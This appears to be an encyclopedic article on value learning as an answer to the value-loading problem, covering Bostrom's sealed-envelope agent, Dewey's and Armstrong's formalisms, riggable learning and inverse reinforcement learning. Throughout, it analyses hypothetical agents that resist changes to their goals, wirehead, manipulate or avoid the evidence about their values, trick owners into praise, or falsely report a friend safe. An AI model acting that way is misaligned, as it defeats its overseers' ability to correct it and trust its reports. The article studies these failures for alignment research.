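# Value learning as a solution to the value-loading problem

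## The value-loading problem and Bostrom's proposal

The value-loading problem is the problem of giving an artificial agent the final goals its makers intend. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, the way most people want to feel well, rather than as a means to something else, the way most people want money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) set out the problem in *Superintelligence*, in a chapter on how a machine far more intelligent than any human could come to have acceptable values. He considered several possible solutions, including value learning, in which the agent's one fixed goal is to satisfy a set of values that it does not yet know and must learn from evidence.

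### Why builders cannot simply write the goal in

Bostrom works with an idealised agent that maximises expected utility. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. For each available action, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the probability of that outcome given the action, then adds up the results. It takes the action with the largest total. The builder has to supply the utility function, and in anything much more complicated than noughts and crosses there are too many outcomes to list, so the function has to be a formula or a rule.

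A builder who wants an agent to promote happiness must define happiness, because programming languages have no built-in term for it. A philosophical paraphrase is not enough, since the definition must ultimately be written in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. Bostrom compares the problem to vision. Finding the pepper jar in a kitchen feels effortless, even though the brain does an enormous amount of computation, and he thinks people underestimate the complexity of their own values for much the same reason.

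An early system may be too simple to represent an intended goal such as happiness, but a system intelligent enough to represent it may resist any change to its existing goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, which gives it a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument covers a wide range of agents, though there are exceptions. For example, an agent might adopt a new goal to win the trust of partners who can inspect its goals. Leaving the machine switched off until it is intelligent enough does not solve the problem either. *Superintelligence 20*, a post for an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, explains that the machine would presumably get its concepts by interacting with the world for a time, and it would already have some motivation while it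 did so.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose criticism the same post quotes at length, thought the difficulty was overblown. He argued that an AI able to manipulate people would need a good grasp of what people consider moral, and he could not see what would then stop its makers from getting it to follow that morality. He suggested choosing a collection of admirable people, now dead, and telling the AI to do nothing that most of them would have seriously disapproved of. Bostrom answers that a machine could know exactly what its makers meant and still be indifferent to it. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *The Value Loading Problem*, makes the same point using David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". For any mind that prefers a flourishing civilisation to a universe of paperclips, one can describe another that has the same beliefs about the world but the opposite preference.

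Davis has turned out to be largely right about understanding. Language models learn usable concepts of happiness and decency from text, and nobody has to define these in terms of memory registers. But a system can still have a concept without pursuing it, and Davis's own proposal needs a machine that already gives weight to what admirable people, now dead, would have thought.

Bostrom finds five other methods inadequate before turning to value learning. Explicit coding, in which programmers write out the whole utility function, might work for an agent that only calculates digits of pi, but he considers it hopeless for human values. Evolutionary selection breeds agents to pass a formal test, and may produce ones that pass without having the values their designers wanted. Reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise a numerical reward signal, so the agent gets better at obtaining reward,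 but reward itself remains its goal. Value accretion would imitate the way people acquire values from experience, but the human mechanism took evolution a very long time to produce and probably suits only human brains. Motivational scaffolding starts the system with a simple interim goal and replaces it later, but by then the system may be able to block the replacement.

### The sealed envelope

Bostrom explains value learning with an example. The builders write a description of some values on a piece of paper and seal it in an envelope. They then create an agent with human-level intelligence and give it the final goal: "Maximize the realization of the values described in the envelope." The agent does not know what the paper says, but it has a prior, the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing the evidence, and it can revise these as it learns about people and what they write.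 Even a little insight into human beings is enough to guess that the paper is more likely to mention reducing injustice or maximising returns to shareholders than covering all lakes with plastic shopping bags.

Such an agent has a strong reason to find out what is written in the letter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the letter specifying human welfare and 0.3 to it specifying digits of pi. Full success at the right value has a utility of 1, and work on the wrong one has a utility of 0. Acting at once on the likelier guess has an expected utility of 0.7. Reading the letter first has an expected utility of 1 minus the utility lost to the delay, so the agent should read first unless that loss is more than 0.3. Almost any value the letter could contain supports the same choice, because the agent will serve that value better once it knows what it is.

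The agent also has a reason to avoid acts it cannot undo. Like agents with most other goals, it would benefit from more resources and computing power, and the fastest way to get them might be to turn the planet into computing hardware and kill everyone on it. Bostrom argues that it would hold back, because if the letter turned out to concern human welfare, killing everyone would have made its goal permanently unachievable.

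This second result depends on the numbers. In the toy case, suppose that converting the planet now, instead of waiting to read the letter, gains 0.1 if the goal in the letter is digits of pi and loses 1 if it is welfare. If the probability of welfare is 0.7, the agent expects to lose 0.7 and gain 0.03, so it waits. If the probability is below one in eleven, it doesn't wait. At 0.05, for example, the expected gain is 0.095 and the expected loss is 0.05, so the agent destroys humanity before reading the letter. Uncertainty about its goal is therefore not enough to make an agent careful. As Bostrom says, the agent must also assign a sufficiently high probability to values that involve human welfare. In a note, he lists sensible initial beliefs among the unsolved parts of the approach, and adds that the agent needs them by the time it is strong enough to subvert its programmers' attempts to correct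 it.

In the envelope example, the goal has to refer to the letter as it stood at a particular time. Otherwise the agent could rewrite the letter to give itself an easier task, such as ensuring that for every integer there is a larger one. In a realistic case there would be no letter, and the agent would have to infer the values from things that contain them only implicitly, such as human brains.

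### A fixed goal and changing beliefs

Bostrom's central claim is that the agent's final goal never changes and that learning alters "only the AI's beliefs about the goal." The agent tries to realise whatever values the letter describes both before and after it opens the envelope, but afterwards it has better information about what those values are. The value criterion is the condition in the goal that determines which utility function is the right one. In this example, the criterion is that the values are the ones the letter describes.

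An agent with a scaffold goal has a reason to stop its makers from installing the next one. The envelope agent has no such reason to resist ordinary learning, because its final goal stays fixed and finding out what the letter says serves that goal. Designs in which the values themselves change lack this advantage. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) describes how agents that act on their current values while learning their future ones have a motive to manipulate the process that selects the new values. The drawback of a fixed goal is that if the builders choose a bad criterion, the agent has the same reason to protect it as any agent has to protect its final goal.

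Reinforcement learning differs from value learning, though both let a machine improve through feedback from its owner. In Bostrom's example, a program learning backgammon gets steadily better at evaluating positions. It learns how useful each position is for obtaining reward. Insofar as such an agent has a final goal, that goal is reward, which it receives as a signal from its environment. A capable enough agent could work out that seizing control of the signal, known as wireheading, yields more reward than doing what its owners wanted to encourage. The philosopher Steve Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, imagines a machine that is rewarded for seeing large piles of paperclips and tapes a photograph of paperclips in front of its own camera.

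A second post from the reading group, *Superintelligence 21*, compares the two kinds of agent when an owner repeatedly praises some of the machine's actions as "friendly". A reinforcement learner may simply aim to hear that word as often as it can, so any trick that gets the owner to say it would work. A value learner would treat the word as a clue to something hidden that it cares about. Tricking the owner would gain it nothing, because the trick would only make the word a worse clue. The value learner might even do things that it does not expect the owner to call friendly, if what it has learned so far supports them.

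One commenter on the post doubted that the difference was real. The owner's remark makes an action a positive example, the commenter argued, so a machine that learns to predict positive examples could just as well learn to extort the remark. The reply was that the remark makes something a training example without making it an instance of what the agent is looking for. That seems right for an agent that already treats the remark as the effect of some further fact and has a goal that refers to that fact. Feedback alone does not supply such a goal, so the builders have to, which is again the task of writing the value criterion.

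Bostrom's criticism of reinforcement learning concerns agents whose final goal is reward, a category in which he included most of the methods in use at the time. Richard Sutton, a leading figure in the field, defines reinforcement learning as a kind of problem and counts any method that solves the problem well as a reinforcement learning method. An agent with a quite different final goal might be good at solving it, so Bostrom's criticism does not show that every system trained with rewards will end up wireheading.

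Petersen raises a more basic objection, that no system can learn a final value. Learning means adjusting in response to some measure of error, which requires a standard of how things should be. If a blow to the head happened to improve someone's thinking, that would not count as learning, because the change was not a response to error. For AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, the standard was winning. It came to value its queen because games tended to go better when it kept the piece, and it would sacrifice the queen whenever that won the game. If a system revised a supposed final value in this way, the standard behind the revision would be its real final value, and the supposed one would be a means to it. Petersen traces the argument back to Aristotle and Hume.

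Bostrom's design is compatible with all of this. The further standard is the value criterion, which the agent neither learns nor revises. It learns only which values meet that criterion. Petersen accepts this as learning a final value in an important sense, provided the goal starts out obscure enough that there is something to discover. His human example is Ebenezer Scrooge, who may have wanted to be happy all along and discovered late that spreading good cheer served that end better than hoarding money. The reply answers the logical objection but leaves the builder with much of the original work. Petersen observes that someone still has to specify a criterion that is largely under human control and that a machine can apply. He also suspects that such an agent would face pressure towards whichever reading of its goal is easiest to satisfy, a counterpart of wishful thinking in which desires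 change to fit the facts.

### Origins and standing

Value learning predates Bostrom's book. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) proposed that a system should not regard its current goals as "correct by definition", but should treat its programmers' statements about friendliness as evidence that might contain a mistake or a typing error. Daniel Dewey formally defined the value-learning agent in 2011, and Bostrom adapted his definition. Nate Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* (2015) examined how a system might learn what to value from labelled examples or by modelling its operators' preferences. From 2016, other researchers developed assistance games, in which a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows.

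In 2014, Bostrom did not think anyone knew how to use value learning to install plausible human values. For safety, the builders would ideally have to fix the goal in place before the system could fully represent human concepts, and the goal would have to keep its meaning through every later major change in how the system represented the world. He did see an unusual benefit. A system that made reasonable guesses about its makers' values would expect them to condemn the mistreatment of simulated minds inside its own computations, so it would avoid such mistreatment from early on. He concluded that value learning was a research programme rather than an available technique, but that it might be the best solution to the value-loading problem if researchers could make it work.

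## Defining the goal of an agent that is unsure of its values

The builder of a value learner must first write the value criterion. If the criterion refers to the letter as it stood at a certain time, the builder must also define time. Bostrom considers defining it by the movements of a clock, but notes that the agent might then conclude, correctly under that definition, that it could change the time by moving the clock's hands. Bostrom's book describes three possible criteria for real human values, which no letter contains.

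### Three candidate criteria

In Yudkowsky's proposal, "external reference semantics", an agent's goal is to bring about some property F. At first the agent knows little about F, except that programmers who talk about "friendliness" are probably trying to convey information about it. The programmers can give the agent hypotheses with a high initial probability, such as that misleading the programmers is unfriendly. The agent may later reject these hypotheses, but it has reason to believe them as long as it trusts the programmers' judgement more than its own. It also models what caused the programmers' statements, so that it can correct for any bias that distorted them.

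Under this criterion, a mistake in the instructions does not have to become part of the agent's goal, but it is hard to tell which parts of the instructions are mistakes. Suppose a programmer's account of friendliness gives extra weight to the programmer's own children. The agent has to decide whether that is a bias to remove or part of what the programmer values, and knowing what caused the programmer to hold the opinion does not settle the question. The builders would need to supply a standard for what counts as distortion, and that standard would determine much of what the criterion requires.

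Bostrom's own suggestion, the "Hail Mary", is to have the agent do what superintelligences elsewhere in the universe would want it to do. The agent would estimate what kinds of superintelligence are likely to arise and weight their preferences by probability, without needing to communicate with them. Bostrom thinks this might be easier to code than human values, because superintelligences may have a distinctive structure that a program could detect inside the agent's model of the world. But the builders might have to write that program before they know how the model will represent anything.

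In the original version of the Hail Mary proposal, the agent would copy the physical structures that alien superintelligences build. Bostrom (2014) explains in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* that the agent would then need a measure of similarity by which a large human is closer to a small one than to a cylinder of the same size and mass. In an alternative version, the agent avoids this need by considering what instructions the aliens would give if they received a description of its situation. Both versions rely on some of the aliens having values fairly close to human ones. Bostrom would try to improve the odds of this by favouring superintelligences with a promising origin, such as those that began as emulations of biological brains. He offers the idea as a fallback in case nobody can implement a better criterion in time.

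Commenters on *Superintelligence 21* raised two further problems. First, if every civilisation deferred to the others in this way, there would be no values to defer to. Second, the most accurate way to predict an alien civilisation might be to simulate its members' minds, which could involve suffering.

The third criterion, from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, defines the right utility function mathematically. The builders collect perhaps gigabytes of data on how one person's brain responds to inputs, and represent that person by the simplest mathematical model that accounts for the data. They also define a virtual room containing a computer with unlimited memory and speed. The right utility function is whatever the modelled person would output after working in that room, possibly with an astronomical number of copies of themselves. Nobody could carry out this calculation, so the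 agent would have to reason about its result as people reason about uncomputed digits of pi.

Once the data are fixed, nothing the agent does in the world can change the answer, so it cannot overwrite its goal the way it could overwrite a letter. The weak point is the definition, since Bostrom says only that the simplest model might turn out to be an emulation of the person. If something else fitted the data more simply, the agent would serve that instead. Even with the right model, the outcome would depend on how one person's judgement held up in conditions no human has experienced.

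### From a sum of rewards to a pool of utility functions

Whichever criterion the builders choose, the agent needs a rule for acting while it is unsure which utility function satisfies it. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, reached one in three steps. The agent and its environment take turns. In each round k, the agent performs an action y and then receives a percept, until round m. Let h stand for a complete history of actions and percepts. A reinforcement learner chooses the action y that maximises

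Σ_h (r_k + … + r_m) P(h | past, y)

P(h | past, y) is the probability of history h, given what has happened so far and the action y. Σ_h is the sum over all possible histories, and r_k to r_m are the rewards from the present round to the last. The rewards are part of what the agent perceives, so it can increase them by wireheading.

The second step replaces the rewards with a utility function over the whole history:

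Σ_h U(h) P(h | past, y)

Such a function can give a low value to any history in which the agent deceives itself, so in principle it removes the incentive to wirehead. The builders still have to write U, though, which is the original value-loading problem. In the third step, Dewey replaces the single U with an average over a pool of utility functions:

Σ_h P(h | past, y) Σ_U U(h) P(U | h)

P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function given the history h. The builders specify what counts as evidence for each candidate and the agent gathers that evidence, so the builders no longer have to write the right utility function themselves.

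Bostrom restates the rule in terms of possible worlds:

arg max over y of Σ_w P(w | E, y) Σ_U U(w) P(V(U) | w)

"arg max over y" picks out the action y that makes the rest of the expression largest. E is all the evidence the agent has, and w is a possible world, so P(w | E, y) is the probability that w is the actual world if the agent does y. U(w) is the value of that world according to U. V(U) is the proposition that U satisfies the value criterion, and P(V(U) | w) is the probability of that proposition if w is the actual world. In the envelope example, P(V(U) | w) is 1 for the utility function that the letter in w describes and 0 for all others. The agent's uncertainty about its values is just uncertainty about which world it is in. No computer could consider every world separately, so a real agent would have to approximate the rule.

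One commenter in the reading group asked why anyone should expect the pool to contain an adequate utility function. If it does not, no amount of evidence will lead the agent to one. Another objected that people who infer someone's goal settle on the most likely candidate, while an agent that averages over many goals may not commit to any of them. But averaging makes the agent careful. In the earlier toy case about converting the planet into computing hardware, suppose the goal of computing digits of pi has a probability of 0.7. An agent that acts only on the most likely goal goes ahead with the conversion, while one that averages expects to gain 0.07 and lose 0.3, so it waits.

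The average also depends on the units of each utility function. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves the preferences it represents unchanged but gives it ten times the weight in the sum. Neither formula includes a rule for comparing the units of different functions.

*Value learners & wireheading*, a blog post on Dewey's formalism, points out that the third rule is a special case of the second, because for any history h the inner sum Σ_U U(h) P(U | h) is a single number and so defines one utility function over histories. Dewey's contribution is therefore a way of specifying the goal, and any flaw in P(U | h) becomes a flaw in the goal. According to the post, an agent that approximates the rule by looking only N steps ahead also has an incentive to modify itself to look N − 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, so that its later decisions stay aimed at the period it cares about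 now.

### Cake or death

An agent that expects its values to change can easily end up avoiding the evidence that would change them. Armstrong demonstrates this in *Motivated Value Selection* with an agent that can produce either one cake or three deaths. One candidate utility function gives a point for each cake and the other a point for each death, and the agent assigns each function a probability of 0.5. It can ask its programmer which is right without using any resources, and the answer will settle the matter. If it doesn't ask, it will produce three deaths, because their expected utility is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and a cake's is 0.5.

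Suppose the agent judges its later acts by its present values. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will bake one, which it now values at 0.5. If the programmer says "death", it will produce three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The answers are equally likely, so asking has an expected value of 1. Not asking has an expected value of 1.5, so the agent does not ask.

The error is to weight each utility function by its probability on current evidence instead of its probability in the world that results, P(V(U) | w). A cake is worth 1 in the world where the programmer says "cake", and three deaths are worth 3 in the world where the programmer says "death". Armstrong calculates in the original blog post, *Cake, or death!*, that asking therefore has an expected utility of 2, so the agent asks.

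Even the correct rule can fail if the agent can predict the programmer's answer but updates its probabilities for the two utility functions only when it hears an answer. Suppose it has worked out that the programmer would say "cake". Asking now scores 1, for a single cake. Not asking leaves the probabilities at 0.5 each and scores 1.5, so the agent again avoids the question. If cakes had been the easy option, the agent would have been eager to hear the same answer and would have given up some utility to get it.

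Dewey had ruled out this kind of manipulation in a footnote, arguing that an agent whose P(U | h) obeys the axioms of probability cannot purposely raise or lower the probability of a utility function. The example shows that obeying the axioms is not enough. The probabilities of the two functions add up to 1 in every possible history, as the axioms require, yet the agent can keep the probability of cake at 0.5 by not asking, when it knows that asking would raise it to 1. Dewey's claim holds only if the agent also has a probability for each utility function before it acts, and this probability does not depend on which action it takes.

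Armstrong calls the missing condition "conservation of expected ethics". For every utility function U and every action a, the agent's expectation of P(V(U)) after a must equal its current P(V(U)). Asking can still move the probability of cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1, as long as the agent considers both outcomes equally likely. An agent that foresees the answer "cake" must already give cake a probability of 1, so it gains nothing by not asking.

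This condition still leaves a loophole for statements that mix facts with values. Suppose the agent can make either three of an easy item or one of a hard item, and will learn whether cake or death is the easy one before it has to choose. With its values split evenly between the two, it will make three of the easy item, for an expected utility of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the hard option is the right one, it would prefer not to hear, because it would then make one of the hard item, for a utility of only 1. Yet the condition holds, since the statement does not favor cake or death and the probability of each stays at 0.5. The statement does change the probabilities conditional on which option is easy. If cake is the easy option, the probability of cake falls from 0.5 to 0. Armstrong therefore requires the equality to hold conditional on any fact. An agent that knows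 what the source would say must then already believe that the hard option is right, whether or not it listens.

An agent that meets the full condition has no incentive to avoid learning its values, and its only incentive to learn them is that it will make better decisions, which can be a substantial benefit. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information about ordinary facts cannot lower an agent's expected utility. In *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, London and Mohseni (2025) prove a similar result for agents that clarify their own values before choosing. Reflection divides a coarse option into finer ones, and the agent can then choose the best of these instead of getting their average. The proof assumes that an option's present value equals the value the agent expects to give it after reflection, which is the same kind of constraint as Armstrong's. Unlike a value learner, which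 has to discover someone else's values, their agent reflects on values it already has.

Armstrong does not know how to build an agent that meets the full condition, and thinks the condition may be too strong to be useful. He offers a cruder design that gives up the fixed goal. The agent maximises one utility function, u, until a signal switches it to another, v. At the switch, two constants adjust its score. One adds what it would have expected from u had the switch failed, and the other subtracts what it now expects from v. The agent expects the same total either way, so it has no motive to block the switch or to bring it about. However, it will sacrifice anything it is going to value later for a tiny gain in what it values now, and it may have no reason to preserve the machinery that updates its values.

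### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of these problems for agents that learn a reward function while acting on it. They describe a learning process by the probability of each reward function given a complete history, which corresponds to Dewey's P(U | h). Their running example is a child who asks one parent which career to pursue and adopts the answer. The banker reward function gives a reward of 10 and the doctor reward function gives 1, because they assume banking provides rewards more easily.

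Suppose the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". By choosing which parent to ask, the child chooses its own reward function. This learning process is *riggable*, meaning that the agent's actions can change its expected reward function, the probability-weighted average of the candidates. A process is unriggable if no action can change that average, a requirement close to Armstrong's first condition.

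A riggable process can lead an agent to act against every goal it might have. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point under both the banker and doctor reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father, even though asking the father is better under both functions. Armstrong and colleagues prove that such a sacrifice never happens when an agent acts optimally under an unriggable process. For any riggable process, some way of reassigning the reward functions makes one happen.

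Unriggable processes can still go wrong. In another of their examples, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss decides whether it plays White or Black. Normally it gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can invert this rule so that it gets the reward if the other side wins. Each reward function has a probability of one half whatever the agent chooses, so the process is unriggable. The agent inverts the rule anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong's conditional requirement rules out this process because, given that the coin lands heads, the agent's choice completely determines its reward function.

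The stronger property is being *uninfluenceable*, which means that the right reward function depends only on the environment, and the agent's probabilities for reward functions follow from its beliefs about which environment it is in. If the child knows that its parents agree on a career but doesn't know which one, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals a fact about the environment that the child cannot alter. If each parent is equally likely to say "banker" or "doctor", independently of the other, the process is unriggable but influenceable. In an environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's choice of which parent to ask determines which career it becomes certain of, so no single reward function can be the right one for that environment.

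A commenter on *Cake, or death!* had suggested something similar. If a "world" specifies what would happen under each of the agent's possible strategies, it includes what the programmer would say if asked, and the agent is in the same world whether or not it asks.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove that, given a large enough set of environments, every unriggable process has the same optimal behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. The equivalent process can be strange. For the child with independent parents, the reward function when both parents would say "banker" could be one and a half times the banker function minus half the doctor function. An agent can therefore learn facts in an orderly way about values that nobody intended.

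They tested simple agents on a version of the career story in a grid of twelve squares. From the starting square, money worth 10 to a banker is one step north and a stethoscope worth 1 to a doctor is one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east, and each step costs 0.1. The mother's answer counts as correct. The standard agent adopts the first answer it hears, and until then weights the banker and doctor reward functions equally. The counterfactual agent pursues the career the mother would name, whether or not it asks her.

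| What the agents know at the start | What the standard agent does | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother would say "banker", the father "doctor" | Goes to hear the mother say it, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four pairs of answers are equally likely | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 on average | 5.0 on average |

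The second row shows the cake or death problem again. The standard agent calculates its own score as 4.9, because half of its reward still comes from the banker function as long as it doesn't ask anyone.

The counterfactual agent is an instance of a general remedy, which the paper illustrates with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago has an uninfluenceable process. If it is told to maximise whatever reward will be in the envelope in an hour, it can write its own. The process becomes uninfluenceable again if the agent is told to maximise the reward that would have been in the envelope in an hour had nobody turned the agent on. The agent can still write a message, but it learns nothing from that message about what would otherwise have been there.

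The remedy assumes that the agent obeys the instruction properly, and the builders still have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent". The remedy also restricts what they can do later. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process that people can modify while it runs "will almost certainly be riggable". Builders who want an uninfluenceable process therefore have to work out much of the criterion rigorously before they switch the agent on.

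## Inferring values from labelled examples and human behaviour

A value criterion determines which utility function is right, but the agent still needs evidence to identify it. People can label outcomes as good or bad, or the agent can infer what people want from what they do. Either kind of evidence fits many different values, so the builders also have to decide how the agent should interpret it.

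### Learning from labelled outcomes

Soares describes a system that builds a causal model of the world, predicts the outcome of each available action, and takes the action whose outcome it rates highest. Labelled examples of outcomes are used to adjust the ratings. He compares this to image recognition, where a program can learn a reliable rule for spotting a cat in a video from labelled pictures, even though nobody can write such a rule by hand.

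In his main example, the system's goal is to make diamond. The programmers think of physics in terms of atoms, and label each training outcome with the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. To connect the labels with the system's predictions, they inspect its model of the world and write a tool that finds the atoms in it. Later the system adopts nuclear physics, whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no atoms in the new model, so no outcome appears to contain diamond.

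The system still acts. Suppose it gives nuclear physics a probability of 99.9% and the old theory 0.1%. Every plan scores zero if nuclear physics is right, so the choice between plans depends entirely on the remaining 0.1%. The system will therefore choose the plan that would make the most diamond if the old theory were true, even though it is almost certain that the theory is false.

Ontology identification is the problem of finding what a value refers to inside an agent's model of the world, even after that model changes. For example, a machine whose model describes protons would need to recognise that a nucleus with six of them belongs to a carbon atom. Soares suggests that the system could reinterpret its training data whenever it finds a better model, but in 2015 he thought this needed new ideas before anyone could formalise it. He expected progress to come from models that describe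 the world at several levels, because people rarely think about their goals in terms of particles. The blog post *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9* adds that training a model to predict people will not find the right level by itself, because human values appear at a level more abstract than biology and scoring a system only on prediction favours a more detailed one.

Even if the system's model of physics never changes, it may learn something other than what the programmers meant. Soares retells a parable about a program trained to detect tanks hidden in woods. The photographers took the pictures of empty woods on a sunny day and the pictures with tanks on a cloudy one, and the program learned to recognise brightness. It passed its tests because the test pictures came from the same two days.

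The same could happen to a system trained on examples of happy people rated high and suffering people rated low. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things that say they are happy are valuable, and the easiest way to make many of them is to build animatronic dolls. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made a similar proposal, to train a recogniser on happy faces, voices and body language and then have a machine maximise what it recognises. He acknowledged the flaw in 2012.

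Outcomes can differ in the number of happy-looking figures, their size and their moral worth. In nearly all human experience the figures are people, roughly two metres tall, so ordinary examples give no information about what to do when these properties vary independently. A system that rates outcomes by number alone will produce as many figures as it can, which favours very small dolls of no moral worth. If the programmers forbid dolls, the system moves to the next best method, such as directly stimulating the pleasure centres of people's brains.

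### Finding out what the labels leave open

Soares concludes that the system has to detect when its examples give no information about a dimension that might matter, and ask its operators about it. He calls this ambiguity identification. But any set of examples leaves countless dimensions open. The system might spend weeks asking about wind patterns and differences in elevation, and the programmers might lose interest before it asks whether brains are necessary.

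Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, solve a small version of this problem for a robot arm. In their example, a person teaching the robot to carry coffee takes little care to keep the arm away from people. The robot rates a movement by a weighted sum of features, such as the arm's distance from a laptop and from the person, and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. A statistical test on the demonstrations finds the features the person taught poorly, and a language model estimates which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-taught features, discards those for the poorly taught ones, and assumes the irrelevant ones have weights near zero.

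Almost all the robot's remaining uncertainty is then about the poorly taught features, so it learns most by asking the person to choose between two movements that differ only in those features. The robot also tells the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, the corrected prior beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the prior and these explanations each improved the inferred reward, and they worked better together.

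The language model supplies the common sense about relevance that Soares's system lacked. However, the method starts from a list of candidate features, and its questions are limited to that list. The dolls are dangerous because the programmers never thought of the feature that distinguishes dolls from people.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

A system with a good enough model of people might not have to ask, because the model would already show that people care more about brains than about breezes. Soares considers building a system that extracts its operators' preferences from such a model, and treats inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) as one way to do it. IRL means inferring someone's reward function from their behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formally introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000).

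In ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner has a reward function and looks for a policy, a rule for what to do in each state of its environment. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the learner observes a policy and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell wanted to model how animals and people learn, and to give machines a reward function for tasks they could learn from a demonstrator. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they thought the reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly than the policy does. A machine that knows the reward function can act in situations the demonstrator never faced, or outperform the demonstrator.

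Inferring a reward function from behaviour never has a unique answer. In the simplest example, from The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it explains any behaviour. To address this, Ng and Russell looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Watching the same person in several environments can narrow the possibilities, provided the learner knows how the person's choices depend on their reward.

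Soares raises a different objection, that a reward function defined only over a person's observations cannot represent what the person cares about beyond those observations. Suppose an operator has a friend who must go into hiding. The system can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend, spend the money on improving the operator's life and report that the friend is safe. If the operator trusts the report, they may prefer what they observe in the second case, though they would be horrified by what actually happened.

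A learner that allows for human mistakes can treat IRL as ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose someone chooses between tea and coffee, and the probability of each choice is proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If tea's reward is higher by 2, they choose tea with probability e² / (e² + 1), or about 88%. If coffee's reward is higher by 2, they choose tea about 12% of the time. A learner that starts with even odds between these hypotheses will give "prefers tea" a probability of about 88% after seeing the person choose tea once, and about 98% after seeing it twice.

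Now suppose that 88% of the time the person chooses the drink they like less. The same two choices then give "prefers coffee" a probability of 98%, because the assumption about how the person's choices relate to their preferences has changed.

### Separating values from mistakes

Learning how rational a person is at the same time as what they want can still leave their preferences uncertain. Suppose the learner gives even odds to the person preferring tea or coffee, and independently gives even odds to the person choosing well or reliably erring. A choice of tea equally supports "wants tea and chooses well" and "wants coffee and reliably errs", so the probability that the person prefers tea stays at 50%, no matter how many cups they order. If the learner instead starts out 90% sure that the person chooses well, the probability rises with each cup but never goes above 90%.

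Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's biases. An observer who knows the policy perfectly still knows only that p(R) produces it, and for any reward function, some planner produces the same policy. More observation cannot help, because the observer can already predict everything the person will do.

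Scientists often choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and show that it favours the wrong answers. Three absurd pairs are always available:

- The person wants nothing, and their planner produces the observed policy whatever the reward.
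- The person is perfectly rational and gets a reward of 1 for each thing they actually do and 0 for anything else.
- The person gets a reward of −1 for each thing they actually do, and their planner always picks the worst option.

Any pair of planner and reward function that explains the policy can generate it, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. The absurd pairs add only a few lines of code to the policy, so they are close to that minimum. A realistic pair has to contain much more, such as how far an irrelevant number shifts the price someone will pay for chocolate, and why it shifts the price of wine less. Reversing the sign of both the realistic reward function and its planner gives another pair that is about as simple and produces the same behaviour, but its reward function is the opposite of what the person values.

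The claim about the absurd pairs is a theorem, given a reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that realistic pairs are more complex, for example because cultures differ in what they count as rational. Even without those arguments, the reversed pair shows that simplicity cannot identify a person's values.

People nevertheless work out each other's preferences all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about human psychology, which they call normative assumptions, that did not come from observing behaviour alone. They think a small number of these might be enough to infer preferences. The assumption that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want already excludes the reversed pair, but not the perfectly rational one, in which a smoker who keeps failing to quit wants to keep failing.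 To exclude that pair, the builders need some account of which actions are mistakes, and that account becomes part of the value criterion.

### How wrong the model of a person can be

No account of human error will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which mistakes in that account an IRL method can tolerate if it has unlimited data. A method that assumes people always act optimally tolerates none. But a method that assumes the exponential rule from the tea example infers a reward with the right optimal policies as long as, in every situation, the person takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. This guarantee fails if the person usually makes the wrong choice in some situation.

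The exponential rule has no such tolerance for a wrong discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose a person gets a reward of 99 for entering a room, −1 for each further step inside and −100 for leaving. If their discount factor is 0.99, the discounted rewards for a visit of any length sum to zero. These rewards never affect what the person does, so an observer cannot tell whether their reward function includes them. With a factor of 0.95, entering and leaving at the next step would gain 99 − 95 = 4. A learner that wrongly assumes 0.95 infers the same reward function whether or not the person's true one includes these rewards, although at 0.95 they would change the best behaviour.

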